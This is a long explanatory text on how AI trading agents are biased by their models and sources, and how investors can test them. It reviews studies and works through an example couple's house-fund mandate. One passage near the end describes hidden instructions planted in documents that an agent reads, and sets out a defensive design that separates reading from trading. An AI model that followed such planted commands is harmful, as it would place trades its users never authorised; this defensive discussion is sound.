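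Agreement within a team of agents can also be misleading. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) asked ten agents, all running the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, for a diversified $10,000 portfolio of five assets. Over seven rounds, each agent saw the others' proposals and revised its own. Okawa ran the debate 50 times at each sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. At low temperatures, the agents agreed within one or two rounds on portfolios that leaned toward the United States, a lean that was weaker at higher temperatures.

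Okawa explains this with a formula that physicists use for magnets. In a choice between two options, let m be the average position of the group, from −1 (all for one option) to +1 (all for the other). Leaving out random noise, the next round's average is

m(next) = tanh[(λz·m + b) / T]

where z is the number of other agents that each agent sees, λ is how strongly it conforms to them, b is its own initial lean and T is the temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. Suppose λz = 1 and each agent has a slight lean of b = 0.1. With T = 2, the group settles at m = 0.10, which means that about 55% of the agents choose the favoured option. With T = 0.5, it climbs to 0.97 within several rounds, and nearly 99% choose it. The initial lean is the same in both cases, but in the second it looks like a near-unanimous verdict.

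In a further test, mixing agents with different temperatures reduced the US lean. The study also reports better returns with less bias, but only over about five weeks, which is too short to mean much. A lean toward the United States is also not always a mistake, because US companies make up more than half of the world's stock market by value. The result does show that ten copies of a model provide weaker evidence than ten independent analysts. Users of such a team can benefit from reading the proposals from before the debate, which show disagreements that the final answer hides.

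### Do the client's facts change the portfolio?

Ross and Lo's April 2026 study is the most direct test of whether a model uses what a client says. The researchers invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75, with different incomes, savings, debts, numbers of dependents, time horizons and attitudes to risk. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the profiles evenly across the range of each characteristic and keeps the characteristics almost uncorrelated, so that the effect of age, for example, can be separated from the effect of income. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano) then built a portfolio for each client from 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

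Because there is no single correct portfolio for a client, the researchers measured which facts the AI's answers depended on rather than grading the answers. For each type of asset, they trained a surrogate, a simpler statistical model that predicts the AI's allocation from the client's facts. If its predictions are good, it shows which facts drive the allocation. For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, the surrogate explained 88% of the variation.

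Ross and Lo then calculated a feature concentration:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here s₁ is the first fact's share of the surrogate's predictive weight, s₂ is the second's, and k is the number of facts. FC is 0.1 if ten facts count equally and 1 if one fact decides everything. For GPT-4o's shareholdings, the client's stated risk tolerance had 88.2% of the weight. The square of that share is 0.78, which is also the reported FC for all facts together, so everything else about the client hardly mattered. The researchers use the term "heuristic collapse" when a decision that should rest on many facts comes to depend on one or two.

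The paper's headline finding is that stated risk tolerance accounts for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models, but its detailed results support that range for shares and bonds in only two of the four. In the table, the middle column gives risk tolerance's share of the weight, and the last two give the effect of requiring a web search.

| Model | Weight on risk tolerance: shares / bonds | Concentration of portfolio, without → with search | Similarity between clients, without → with search |
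|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% / 74% | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.26 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% / 58% | 0.19 → 0.15 | 0.33 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% / 39% | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% / 52% | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.36 → 0.43 |

The newer models spread the weight more widely across the user's facts, but risk tolerance still carried the most weight for both shares and bonds in all four. Relying heavily on one fact can be appropriate. GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts depended mostly on whether the user had an education goal, which made sense because one of the products was a college savings plan.

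The models can also be defended on risk tolerance, but Ross and Lo have the stronger argument when the money is needed on a fixed date. Merton's rule has no term for age, income or time horizon, and an earlier test of 32 models by Fieberg and colleagues, which Ross and Lo cite, treated the same pattern as broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo reply that this leaves out the client's capacity to bear a loss. The clients' horizons ran from under five years to over thirty, and that difference should change a portfolio a great deal.

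The study covers only one company's models and one set of instructions. Because the clients' characteristics are uncorrelated, some clients are unlikely, such as one with a tiny income and millions in savings. A fact's predictive weight also depends on how widely it varies in the sample. The exact percentages might change with real clients.

Web search made the portfolios more diversified, as the lower concentration scores in the table show. But for the three GPT-5.4 models, it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. The similarity score for two clients is the sum of the smaller of their weights in each product, divided by the sum of the larger weights. Two clients with 60/40 and 40/60 splits between the same two funds would score 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67.

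The instructions required every model to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions. None of this information is specific to the client, so the searches added much the same information for each of a thousand clients. Search reduced the dependence on risk tolerance in some cases. For GPT-4o's cash holdings, risk tolerance's share of the weight fell from 82% to 42%, but for Mini's shareholdings it rose from 54% to 63%. The models almost never searched unless the instructions required it. They used search for none of the profiles when it was merely available, and for 0.7% when the instructions encouraged it.

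Two other AI models also compared the explanations written with and without search, for 100 clients per model. For GPT-5.4, they always judged that the explanation written with search made better use of current market conditions. But search had also made GPT-5.4's portfolios less individual, so a more convincing explanation is poor evidence that a portfolio fits the client better.

### A test for the couple's account

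The couple can run a small version of this study. With the agent unable to trade, they give it a short description of their situation and ask what percentage to hold in shares. The description should leave out the mandate's 35% target, because the model could copy it. They then change one fact at a time and run each version at least five times, always in a new conversation.

| Version | A sound answer |
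|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Varies a little, which shows the normal spread |
| House needed in two years instead of five | Far fewer shares, and a warning about the target |
| One partner has lost a job | No more shares than before, and questions about deposits and emergency savings |
| "Cautious" becomes "adventurous" | Perhaps more shares, but not more than the 15% loss limit allows |
| The house will be brick | No change |

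In the two-year version, the couple has $20,530 in the account and 24 deposits left to make, for a total of $33,250 before any growth. Reaching $60,000 would take a return of more than 40% a year. An agent that recommends more shares to close the gap puts reaching the target ahead of protecting the couple's savings. A good agent would move most of the money out of shares and tell the couple to change the date, the deposits or the price of the house.

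A lost job mainly reduces the couple's capacity to recover from losses. If their monthly deposit falls from $530 to $265, replacing a 15% loss of about $3,080 takes almost twelve months instead of six. If their attitude to risk hasn't changed, a model that uses only attitude will recommend the same portfolio.

Suppose the original version gives 35%, 40%, 35%, 30% and 35% in shares, and the two-year version gives 30%, 35%, 35%, 30% and 30%. The average falls from 35% to 32%, but all the new answers lie within the range of the old ones. If changing "cautious" to "adventurous" moves the average by 20 points, the agent has the problem that Ross and Lo describe. Five answers per version are enough to detect a large failure but not a subtle one.

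The couple should then repeat the test with the full mandate. With the house two years away, the agent should apply the 20% target and ask both partners to approve a sale of about $3,100 in shares. After a job loss, it should place no order, because the mandate ends when their jobs change.

### Preferences the models bring with them

When a mandate leaves room for choice, the model's own leanings can influence what it picks. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models for such leanings: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Mistral-24B. For 427 large US companies, a seventh model invented equally strong arguments for buying and selling, each predicting a 5% price change. Each of the six models saw a balanced set ten times, in random order, and had to choose "buy" or "sell". The researchers reasoned that because the evidence was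 balanced, a consistent choice must come from something the model learned in training.

The preference score is the absolute difference between the number of buys and sells, divided by ten. A score of 1 means the model always made the same choice. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest companies in the sample and 0.67 for the smallest. GPT-4.1's scores were nearly the same, at 0.43 for the largest and 0.40 for the smallest. Scores also varied by sector. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.96 for energy and 0.75 for makers of everyday consumer goods.

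The score can't establish the paper's conclusion that most of the models favour large companies, because it doesn't distinguish buying from selling. A model that always sold energy shares would get the same score as one that always bought them. The score measures how firmly a model decides, and one would expect firmer decisions about famous companies if the training data contain more text about them.

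Another part of the study does measure direction, by setting an argument for buying recent winners (momentum) against one for buying recent losers (a contrarian strategy). All six models chose the contrarian side more often, four of them by a statistically significant margin. The models almost always switched when given only arguments against their preference. They switched far less often when given even a few supporting arguments as well, although the opposing arguments were always more numerous. In the momentum test, most models switched less than 60% of the time even when the opposing argument predicted a 15% move and the supporting one only 5%.

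Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan found the opposite tilt in *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), the working paper behind the newspaper quotation that "AI takes risk". They collected stock recommendations from several models every day, and the recommendations leaned toward momentum, large companies and highly valued shares. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026), the paper covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and concluded that the models chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received.

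The two studies used different models and different methods, and either difference could explain the contradiction. A model that names stocks freely will tend to name those in the news, which have often just risen, while a model that picks from invented arguments has no headlines to follow. The daily recommendations are closer to what an agent does for a user, but neither result shows a fixed "AI style" that users could simply correct for.

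Product bias is a narrower preference, for particular companies or products. Lee and colleagues cite two earlier ways of studying it. One measured how a company's name changed the model's reading of a single sentence, and the other looked for favoured stocks across many scenarios. They consider both too simple because real analysis involves conflicting evidence. Models also differ in how they concentrate their picks. *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (2025) compared the reasons a dozen models gave for their stock choices within sectors. All the models stressed leading companies and growth, but Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 put extra money into the top performers, while GPT-4o and o4-mini recommended equal weights within similar groups.

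The couple avoid most of this by permitting only two broad funds. An agent that favors chip makers can't change what a fund that tracks the whole market holds.

### Risk, and different answers to the same instruction

How much risk the models recommend seems to depend heavily on what they are asked. Carlin and colleagues asked for stocks and got undiversified portfolios. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that people had written about their own finances, and found that GPT-5.2 mostly recommended diversified share funds. On average, it recommended holding about 65% in shares, with the proportion falling after the age of 45. Some of the advice included individual stocks or assets such as gold and cryptocurrency, but each made up only 2% to 3% of financial wealth on average among those who held them.

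That is reasonable advice for retirement savings but far too risky for the couple's house fund. With 65% of the fund in shares, a 35% fall in share prices would cut its value by about 23%. They would need to say what the money is for. Even then, the advice can depend on the user's gender. In the study, men and women received different recommendations for how much to hold in shares. About two thirds of the gap came from differences in how they wrote their prompts. The remaining third appeared when the researchers changed only the gender label on identical prompts.

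*Biased Echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) examined five dimensions of portfolio risk and concluded that advice from language models increases the risks private investors take. Together with the GPT-5.2 results, this suggests that the risk comes less from a general tendency to favour shares than from which equity investments the models choose.

Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, reports that in recent real-money contests most models lost money, traded too often and made "wildly different decisions" under the same instructions. This is some evidence that answers to one instruction vary, but the article doesn't name the contests, and it is unclear whether the decisions differed between models or between repeated runs of the same model.

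Lee and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence because it tested each model ten times on the same arguments. GPT-4.1's average score was roughly 0.42, which means that about seven of its ten decisions went one way and three the other. Ten coin tosses would split about six to four on average. With balanced evidence, GPT-4.1 was therefore only slightly more consistent than a coin, while Llama 4 Scout made the same choice more than nine times in ten. The changing order of the arguments may explain part of the variation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers warn that models trained to reason might just compare the numbers.

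The models that decided most consistently across runs were also among the hardest to move with contrary evidence, so consistency alone doesn't show good judgement. On questionnaires about investing, too, *Investor risk profiles of large language models* found that GPT's answers varied the most and Gemini's were remarkably stable. A user who wants stable orders does better to narrow the decision than to look for a model that always gives the same answer. The couple's rule for the monthly deposit, for example, leaves the agent no balanced arguments to decide between.

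### The case for using an agent

The best argument for an AI adviser comes from comparing its advice with what people do on their own. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's advice, including random shocks such as a change of job. More of the simulated people than real people held diversified funds, built up savings and reduced their shareholdings with age, as economic theory recommends. MIT Sloan reports that in many cases simulated wealth passed $1 million by retirement. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice for decades, which is optimistic. An agent that carries out the deposits and rebalancing would make the advice easier to follow.

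An agent can also apply the same rule after a bad month as after a good one. Gutierrez called his agent a version of himself "with no emotions". This consistency depends more on the written rule than on the model, and a robo-adviser offers it too. An agent also costs less than a human manager. A manager who charges 1% a year would take $200 from the couple's $20,000, and might not accept so small an account. The agent would need about a dozen short sessions a year to carry out their mandate.

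Direct comparisons with human professionals are rarer. Ross and Lo cite a 2025 study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which AI advisers matched human advisers at drawing out clients' preferences, but performed badly when they got those preferences wrong.

*Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (Caner, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of the second design with human stock picking. One language model screened the companies in the S&P 500 by size, valuation and recent price gains, and another scored the news about them. An optimiser then set the weights for the stocks that both had chosen, about 20 on average. From October 2021 to April 2024, the resulting portfolio returned 37.3% a year, while one based on human analysts' recommendations returned 3.3%. The AI portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 1.09, compared with about 0.27 for the analyst-based portfolio and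 0.27 for the index.

Most of the risk-adjusted performance came from the optimiser. Without any screening, it returned 18.0% a year with a volatility of about 18%, a Sharpe ratio of roughly 1.01. The AI screening raised the ratio only to 1.09 and almost doubled the volatility, to 34%. Caner and colleagues also picked the best combination of weighting method and objective by its results in the test period, which inflates the figures. The human analysts in this comparison were recommending stocks to the market in general, not advising a couple who need $60,000 in five years. A portfolio with a volatility of 34% would be unsuitable for that couple whatever its Sharpe ratio.

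## Choosing the agent's sources, and how they tilt returns

If an agent's sources and its model's training data cover some companies better than others, its portfolio may lean toward the well-covered ones for reasons unrelated to their prospects. This source tilt is a bet the investor didn't choose, and it can raise or lower returns.

Under the couple's mandate, the agent's choice of sources can do little to tilt returns. The agent needs the date, two fund prices, and the account's balances and history, and it may not treat news as a reason to wait. Sources matter far more when an investor gives an agent $10,000 and tells it to buy the best companies on a list of 100.

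### What the agent asks, and what there is to find

An agent usually writes its own search queries, and their wording can partly determine its conclusion before it reads any sources. For example, a search for "reasons to buy bank shares" will tend to return different pages from a search for "risks of bank shares".

Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, measured how much of this effect comes from the query. They had twelve models read passages from 3,575 annual and quarterly reports by large US companies. Each model took on roles, such as a short seller (who profits when a share falls), and scored the evidence in each report from −1 (bad for the share) to +1 (good). The instructions defined this score as a neutral measure, whatever the role. In one version of the test, the role also shaped the search for passages, while in another, every role received the same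 eight passages.

For the four roles with the strongest effects, taking on a role moved the supposedly neutral score by 0.20 on average when the role also shaped the search query. When the models received identical passages, 69% of that effect remained, so most of it came from how they interpreted the text. The query still mattered in some cases. For a 2021 report showing a 93% rise in revenue at the chip maker AMD, one model's score as a short seller differed by 0.50 depending on which passages it received. The search in this test could only choose among passages of a single report. The query probably matters more on the open web, where it can lead to different documents.

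Changing the wording of the instructions can partly remedy this. Describing an attitude as a fact about the user affected the neutral score less than assigning the same attitude to the model as a role. For the short seller's attitude, the effect was typically 73% smaller. "The user wants to avoid large losses" is therefore safer than "you are a cautious risk manager". The investor can also set the query in advance, for example as "latest annual report of" followed by the company's name.

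An agent that reads social media can only find what people have posted, so it will find plenty about a few famous companies and almost nothing about many others. *Talking to Digital Twins* (2026) compares the public posts of finfluencers, people who give investment tips on social media, with interviews of AI imitations of them. The interviews produced views on 21,410 combinations of a stock and a date, but only 15.2% of these had a matching public post. The posts clustered on large companies, many of them in technology. About half of the companies had posts on no more than four days.

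A small calculation shows how uneven news coverage changes a portfolio. Suppose an agent chooses from 100 stocks, of which 20 get ten stories a week each and the other 80 get one each. Each story is positive with probability 0.3, independently of the other stories and of the company's prospects, so the news contains no information about returns. The agent shortlists every stock with at least one positive story.

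A well-covered stock makes the shortlist if at least one of its ten stories is positive. The chance of this is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, so on average about 19.4 of the 20 well-covered stocks qualify. Each of the other 80 stocks has a 30% chance, so on average 24 qualify. The well-covered stocks make up 20% of the original list but about 45% of the shortlist.

If the well-covered stocks then lag the rest by 3 points a year, an equal-weighted shortlist returns 0.45 × 3, or about 1.3 points, less than holding only the little-covered stocks. Holding all 100 equally returns 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 points, less. The tilt therefore costs about 0.7 points a year, or $74 on $10,000. If the well-covered stocks lead by 3 points, the tilt adds the same amount to the investor's return, and the gain will look like skill.

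The size and direction of the tilt depend on how the agent counts the stories:

| A stock makes the shortlist if | Share of shortlist from the well-covered 20 | Effect on yearly return if they lag by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| At least one story is positive | 45% | −0.7 points |
| At least two stories are positive | 100% | −2.4 points |
| Every story is positive | Almost 0% | +0.6 points |
| One story, picked at random for each stock, is positive | 20% | None |

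Requiring two positive stories instead of one excludes every stock with only one story, which tilts the list toward companies with more coverage. Requiring every story to be positive tilts it toward companies with less coverage, because a company with one story is much more likely to pass than a company with ten. Only the last rule removes the tilt, because the agent reads the same amount about each company.

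Real stories overlap, which weakens the effect. If the ten stories about a company covered only three separate events, the well-covered stocks would make up about 35% of the first shortlist instead of 45%.

### Ranking, cut-off and summary

A search ranks the documents it finds, and the model may then rank them again by choosing which to rely on. The name of a source can influence that choice. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models articles about 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose among three articles from outlets on the political left, centre and right. When the researchers swapped only the outlets' names between articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably. Larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones.

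Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. A positive instruction worked better in another test, where models chose among sellers on Amazon. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48%. These results suggest that "use the company's latest filing first" will work better than "be impartial", but neither test involved investments, so an investor would have to check.

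*Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites earlier work in which models choosing between two financial options changed their answers when the order of the options changed. The agent's program can ask the model again with the order reversed and treat a changed answer as no clear preference.

Some ranking programs also favour machine-written text, which is now common in the news. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a detector flagged about 9% of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or fully AI-generated. Xion and Nejdl studied dense retrievers in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026). These programs turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, then rank the passages by how closely their lists match the query's. The researchers mixed human-written passages with a language model's paraphrases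 of them.

In a test with scientific claims, the retriever Contriever scored 27.7 for putting the right human-written passage first and 22.7 for the machine-written version. After further training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries and answers, its preference reversed, with scores of 24.0 and 31.0. Other retrievers began with different preferences, some of which depended on the test, so the preference for machine-written text seems to come from training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) similarly suggests that the training examples teach a retriever to treat surface features of the text as signs of relevance. None of these retrieval tests used financial news, so the size of the effect on an investing agent is unknown.

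The cut-off determines how far down the ranking the agent reads. In the example with 100 stocks, there are 280 stories a week, and 200 of them (71%) concern the 20 well-covered companies. An agent that reads ten stories at random will read roughly seven on these companies, and has less than a 4% chance of reading the only story about any particular little-covered stock. Reading more stories helps, but it helps more if the program gives the model one filing and one news story for every company, so that no company's coverage displaces the others'.

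In the last step, the model condenses the documents into a summary or a recommendation, and it may repeat someone else's opinion instead of weighing the facts. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models agreed with analysts' ratings significantly more often when the reports they read contained those ratings. The study also tested fake opinions and concluded that models are prone to follow them too. An agent's program can remove ratings and price targets before the model reads a report, but some of the analyst's opinion remains, because an analyst who rates a share "buy" also chooses facts that support the rating.

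### Foreign bias

*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) provides the best evidence that missing news can tilt a model's forecasts. The researchers gave ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, the name and ticker of each of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. For each company, both models wrote a short description and predicted the share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after the models' training data ended.

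ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, or 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were also higher and its descriptions more positive. These more optimistic forecasts were less accurate, missing by about 12% more than DeepSeek's on price and about 68% more on earnings. The researchers call ChatGPT's greater optimism "foreign bias", since it reverses the home bias of human investors, who hold too many shares from their own country.

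They trace the difference to news coverage. Between mid-2022 and mid-2024, the average company in the sample appeared in about 27 articles in a database of Chinese financial media and fewer than two in a database of US media. For each company, they measured the gap in negative news as

(C − U) / (C + U)

where C is the number of negative Chinese articles and U is the number of negative US articles. A company with nine negative Chinese articles and one negative US article scores 0.8, close to the sample average of 0.78. They calculated the gap in positive news in the same way.

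ChatGPT's forecasts became more optimistic relative to DeepSeek's as negative news became more concentrated in Chinese media. ChatGPT's implied price forecast was about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's for a company whose negative news appeared only in Chinese media, but about 0.7 yuan lower for a company whose positive news appeared only there. The direction of the bias depends on which news is missing, so an investor can't correct it by marking down every forecast for a foreign company.

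In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues gave both models summaries of all the available Chinese articles about each company from those two years. DeepSeek's forecasts hardly changed on average, while ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan. The estimated difference between the models' price forecasts went from +2.4 to −0.8 yuan and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers call the remaining difference negligible. That description fits the earnings forecasts, where the difference fell from 0.40 to 0.02 yuan, better than it fits the price forecasts.

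Letting both models search the web was less effective, cutting the price difference by 78%. The researchers suggest that search results contain more irrelevant material than a collection of articles about the company. Ross and Lo found that search can also make different clients' portfolios more alike. Asking in Mandarin without adding news reduced the bias by only about a third. An investor who wants an opinion on a foreign company should therefore supply local news directly, in the local language.

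Two further tests support the news explanation. The models did not differ significantly on 5,844 US companies, which both probably know well, or on 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, which neither could know anything about. Zhang (2026), a discussant of the paper, suggested instead that ChatGPT has had less contact with Chinese users. The test with added news counts against this as the main cause, since a few article summaries don't give a model more contact with Chinese users. But nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the training data, so the evidence remains indirect.

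The 12.5% also likely overstates the error of a trading agent, because the models had to forecast prices without current market data, while an agent connected to a broker can look up today's price. A smaller error can still matter, because an optimiser can turn a small change in a forecast into a large change in a holding.

### Old and invented figures

A figure that was correct when published can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. Suppose the couple's agent uses a month-old price for the share fund. It counts $7,200 in shares and $13,330 in bonds, and puts the new $530 into bonds. But the share fund has since fallen by 10%, so the shares are worth $6,480. With the deposit, the account holds $20,340. Shares are $639 below their 35% target and bonds were already $109 above theirs before the deposit was invested, so with the current price, the same rule would have put the whole deposit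 into shares.

Old news is harder to spot than an old price because a website can publish a new article about an old event. Paul Tetlock's *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (2011), which *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) cites, measured how closely each news story resembled previous stories about the same company. Share prices moved less on repeated news, but part of the movement tended to reverse over the following week. Individual investors traded more aggressively on repeated news. An agent that treats every new article as new information could make the same mistake, and a search that ranks recent pages first would make that more likely.

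A useful record of each item contains three dates: when the event happened, when the source published it and when the agent fetched it. The agent's program can then refuse a fund price from before the last trading day, and treat a story as new only if the event is new. For company accounts, the program also has to check for later corrections, since the first version of a report may no longer be valid.

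Some figures were never correct. In the study of American newspapers, articles that the detector flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely to contain invented claims than those it labelled human-written. The detector can misclassify articles, and the ratio may not hold for financial reporting because the study covered news in general. An agent's own model can also invent a number when a search finds nothing. The program can prevent much of this by copying prices and balances directly from the broker's tools, so the model never has to restate them. If a number has no source or date, the program should treat it as missing, and the couple's mandate then requires the agent to ask both partners.

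Brokers leave most of this checking to the customer. Seven members of the US Congress wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, with questions about trading agents (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). According to their letter, brokers warn in their disclosures that agents may act on incomplete or outdated information, and that brokers may not guarantee the accuracy of an agent's output or audit the agent.

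### Who profits from what the agent reads

A broker that offers an agent influences what the agent reads by choosing which data services to connect and which to switch on by default. Robinhood sells several such services and earns money when customers trade. This creates a conflict of interest, because a feed that prompts more trades can benefit the broker even if the trades do not benefit the customer. The conflict does not show that Robinhood or any other broker has chosen its feeds to increase trading.

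More feeds can cause more trading even if none of them is deliberately misleading. Suppose an agent checks one feed each morning and trades if it finds a signal. If the feed gives a false signal on 2% of days, the agent will make about five pointless trades in a year of 250 trading days. With ten independent feeds of the same quality, the chance of at least one false signal on a given day is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so the agent will trade for no reason on about 46 days a year. Even without a commission, each trade costs money because buyers usually pay slightly more than sellers receive. Sales may also be taxable.

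Commercial interests can also bias the documents an agent reads. Companies write their own press releases, fund providers write marketing pages, and websites may earn money by sending customers to a product. The letter to the SEC warns that training data may also contain "biased or conflicted information" that favours certain companies, products or trading strategies. An investor cannot remove a slant the model learned in training the way they can remove a paid feed from the agent's tools.

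The Amazon test by Khan and colleagues shows how an agent might help its user even when that goes against a platform's interests. Amazon's program for choosing the default seller heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped. The language models gave more weight to price and customer ratings, but they could do this only because they received the full list of sellers. If a broker shows an agent only the funds the broker prefers, the agent can't choose a cheaper one that the broker left out.

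The investor should find out who pays for each source and whether the agent can work without it. The couple can get facts about their two funds, such as fees and holdings, from the official fund documents instead of articles that compare products.

### Planted information and hidden instructions

Some text that an agent reads may be there to mislead it. Planted information is false or slanted material that someone publishes to influence investors or their agents. A hidden instruction is text inside a document that a model may treat as a command from its user, because it receives both the user's instructions and the documents as text. The members of Congress asked the SEC whether it had assessed both risks.

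The first defence against false information is to use primary filings, the reports that companies submit to a regulator. The agent should fetch them from the regulator's own website, where outsiders can't easily alter them. Companies can also face legal penalties for false statements in filings. However, managers write the filings and may present bad results favourably, and a quarterly report doesn't cover last week's events.

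The program should also check each source's address against a stored list, because models don't recognise sources reliably. In one test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its social-media handle.

When a claim doesn't appear in any filing, the agent can require a second source to confirm it. If two sources are each wrong about a certain kind of claim 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. If the second always copies the first, both will be wrong 5% of the time, and if it copies half the time, about 2.6%. Ten articles based on one press release therefore count as one source. The agent should trace each article to its origin and take no action if it can't find a second origin.

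Hidden instructions need a different defence, because a document can contain them even if all its facts are correct. The safest approach is to separate reading from trading. One model, which has no access to the broker, reads the documents and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the company, a figure, its date and its source. Ordinary software checks that each field contains the right kind of value and discards everything else. A second model, which never receives the documents, decides what to trade based on the form and the mandate. The software checks each order against the list of permitted assets and the limits before sending it.

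With this design, a misleading document can still cause a wrong number, so the agent needs the other checks too. But the document cannot make the reading model place an order, because that model has no tool for that. The protection weakens if the form has a large free-text field, because instructions could pass through it to the second model. An instruction to ignore commands in documents is worth adding, but it works only if the model complies.

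The couple's agent is easier to protect because it doesn't need to read web pages. If the program enforces the mandate, even a corrupted decision about the monthly deposit can only put $530 into the wrong one of two permitted funds or leave it in cash.

### Removing a source and running the decision again

According to *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026), no standard framework existed for assessing all the biases of language models in finance. But an investor can test an agent's sources without special tools by having the agent choose a portfolio, changing one source, and having it choose again. The difference between the two portfolios measures that source's influence.

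For a fair comparison, everything else has to stay the same. The investor saves copies of the documents, fixes the date and prices, and uses the same model version and instructions in every run. As in the couple's test of whether the agent used their facts, the agent must not be able to trade, and the investor averages the weights over at least five separate runs of each version being compared.

The change between two portfolios is

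D = ½ × (|w₁ − v₁| + |w₂ − v₂| + … + |wₙ − vₙ|)

where w₁ is the weight of the first asset in the original portfolio, v₁ is its weight after the change, and n is the number of assets. D is the share of the portfolio that the investor would have to move to get from one to the other. The result might look like this for the investor with $10,000:

| Version | Large technology companies | Other large companies | Small companies | Cash | D |
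|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | |
| Nothing changed, five new runs | 38% | 31% | 21% | 10% | 2% |
| News feed removed | 25% | 35% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Company filings removed | 42% | 30% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Source names swapped, text unchanged | 30% | 34% | 26% | 10% | 10% |

The second row shows how much the portfolio varies when the runs are repeated, so a change of 2% means little. Removing the news feed moves 15% of the portfolio, or $1,500, and the holding in large technology companies falls by 15 points. If these companies lag the others by 3 points a year, the tilt from the news feed lowers the portfolio's return by about 0.45 points a year. Removing the filings changes the portfolio no more than repeating the runs does, which should worry an investor who thought the agent was analysing company accounts. The last row applies the label swap from Khan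 and colleagues' news test. Part of the portfolio evidently depends on the source's name rather than its content.

The investor can also replace a source with another of the same kind or add a new one. Only adding a source can reveal a gap, because removing existing sources can't show the effect of news that the agent never had. Cao and colleagues found the foreign bias in Chinese stocks partly by adding Chinese news. In the couple's audit, adding or removing a news feed should leave the monthly order unchanged, because their mandate rules out news as a reason to wait. If the order changes in more than an occasional run, the agent is not following the mandate.

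A source can have influence even when D is small. If two news sites carry the same agency story, removing either one changes nothing, so the investor has to remove both. Lee and colleagues found that a model's preference can persist when only part of the evidence for it is removed. They also measured how evenly a model's probabilities were split between "buy" and "sell". DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured one option when the evidence was balanced, but its probabilities were much more evenly split when most of the evidence opposed its preference. An audit that records only the final decision can miss this shift.

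The audit also can't remove what the model learned in training. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), a model ranked the 20 most attractive value stocks (shares that look cheap for what the company earns or owns) from about 500 large US companies. It was given each company's financial figures and told to rank strictly by them, but hiding the ticker symbols still changed the ranking. An investor can add this test by replacing company names with codes, although a model may recognise a famous company from its figures alone. The audit doesn't test interpretation either. The role effects that Asaad and colleagues measured mostly remained when every role read identical passages, so an agent can still read a balanced set of sources with a slant.

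Finally, D measures a source's influence, not its quality. A source that changes the portfolio may be biased, or it may have supplied a fact the others lacked. The investor can't tell from the weights in the table whether 40% or 25% in large technology companies is better. The result also applies only to the day of the audit. A news feed that changes nothing in a quiet week may have a large effect during a crash, so the investor should include documents from a turbulent week. The investor should also repeat the audit whenever the model or a feed changes.

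## Testing an agent before it manages money

An audit of an agent's sources shows what influences its portfolio, but not whether the portfolio is good. To test that, developers usually run a backtest, in which the agent trades through past market data and a program calculates what it would have earned. A good result may reflect skill, but it may also come from news given to the agent before its real publication date, a model whose training data included how the period ended, a stock list that leaves out failed companies, a rising market or luck.

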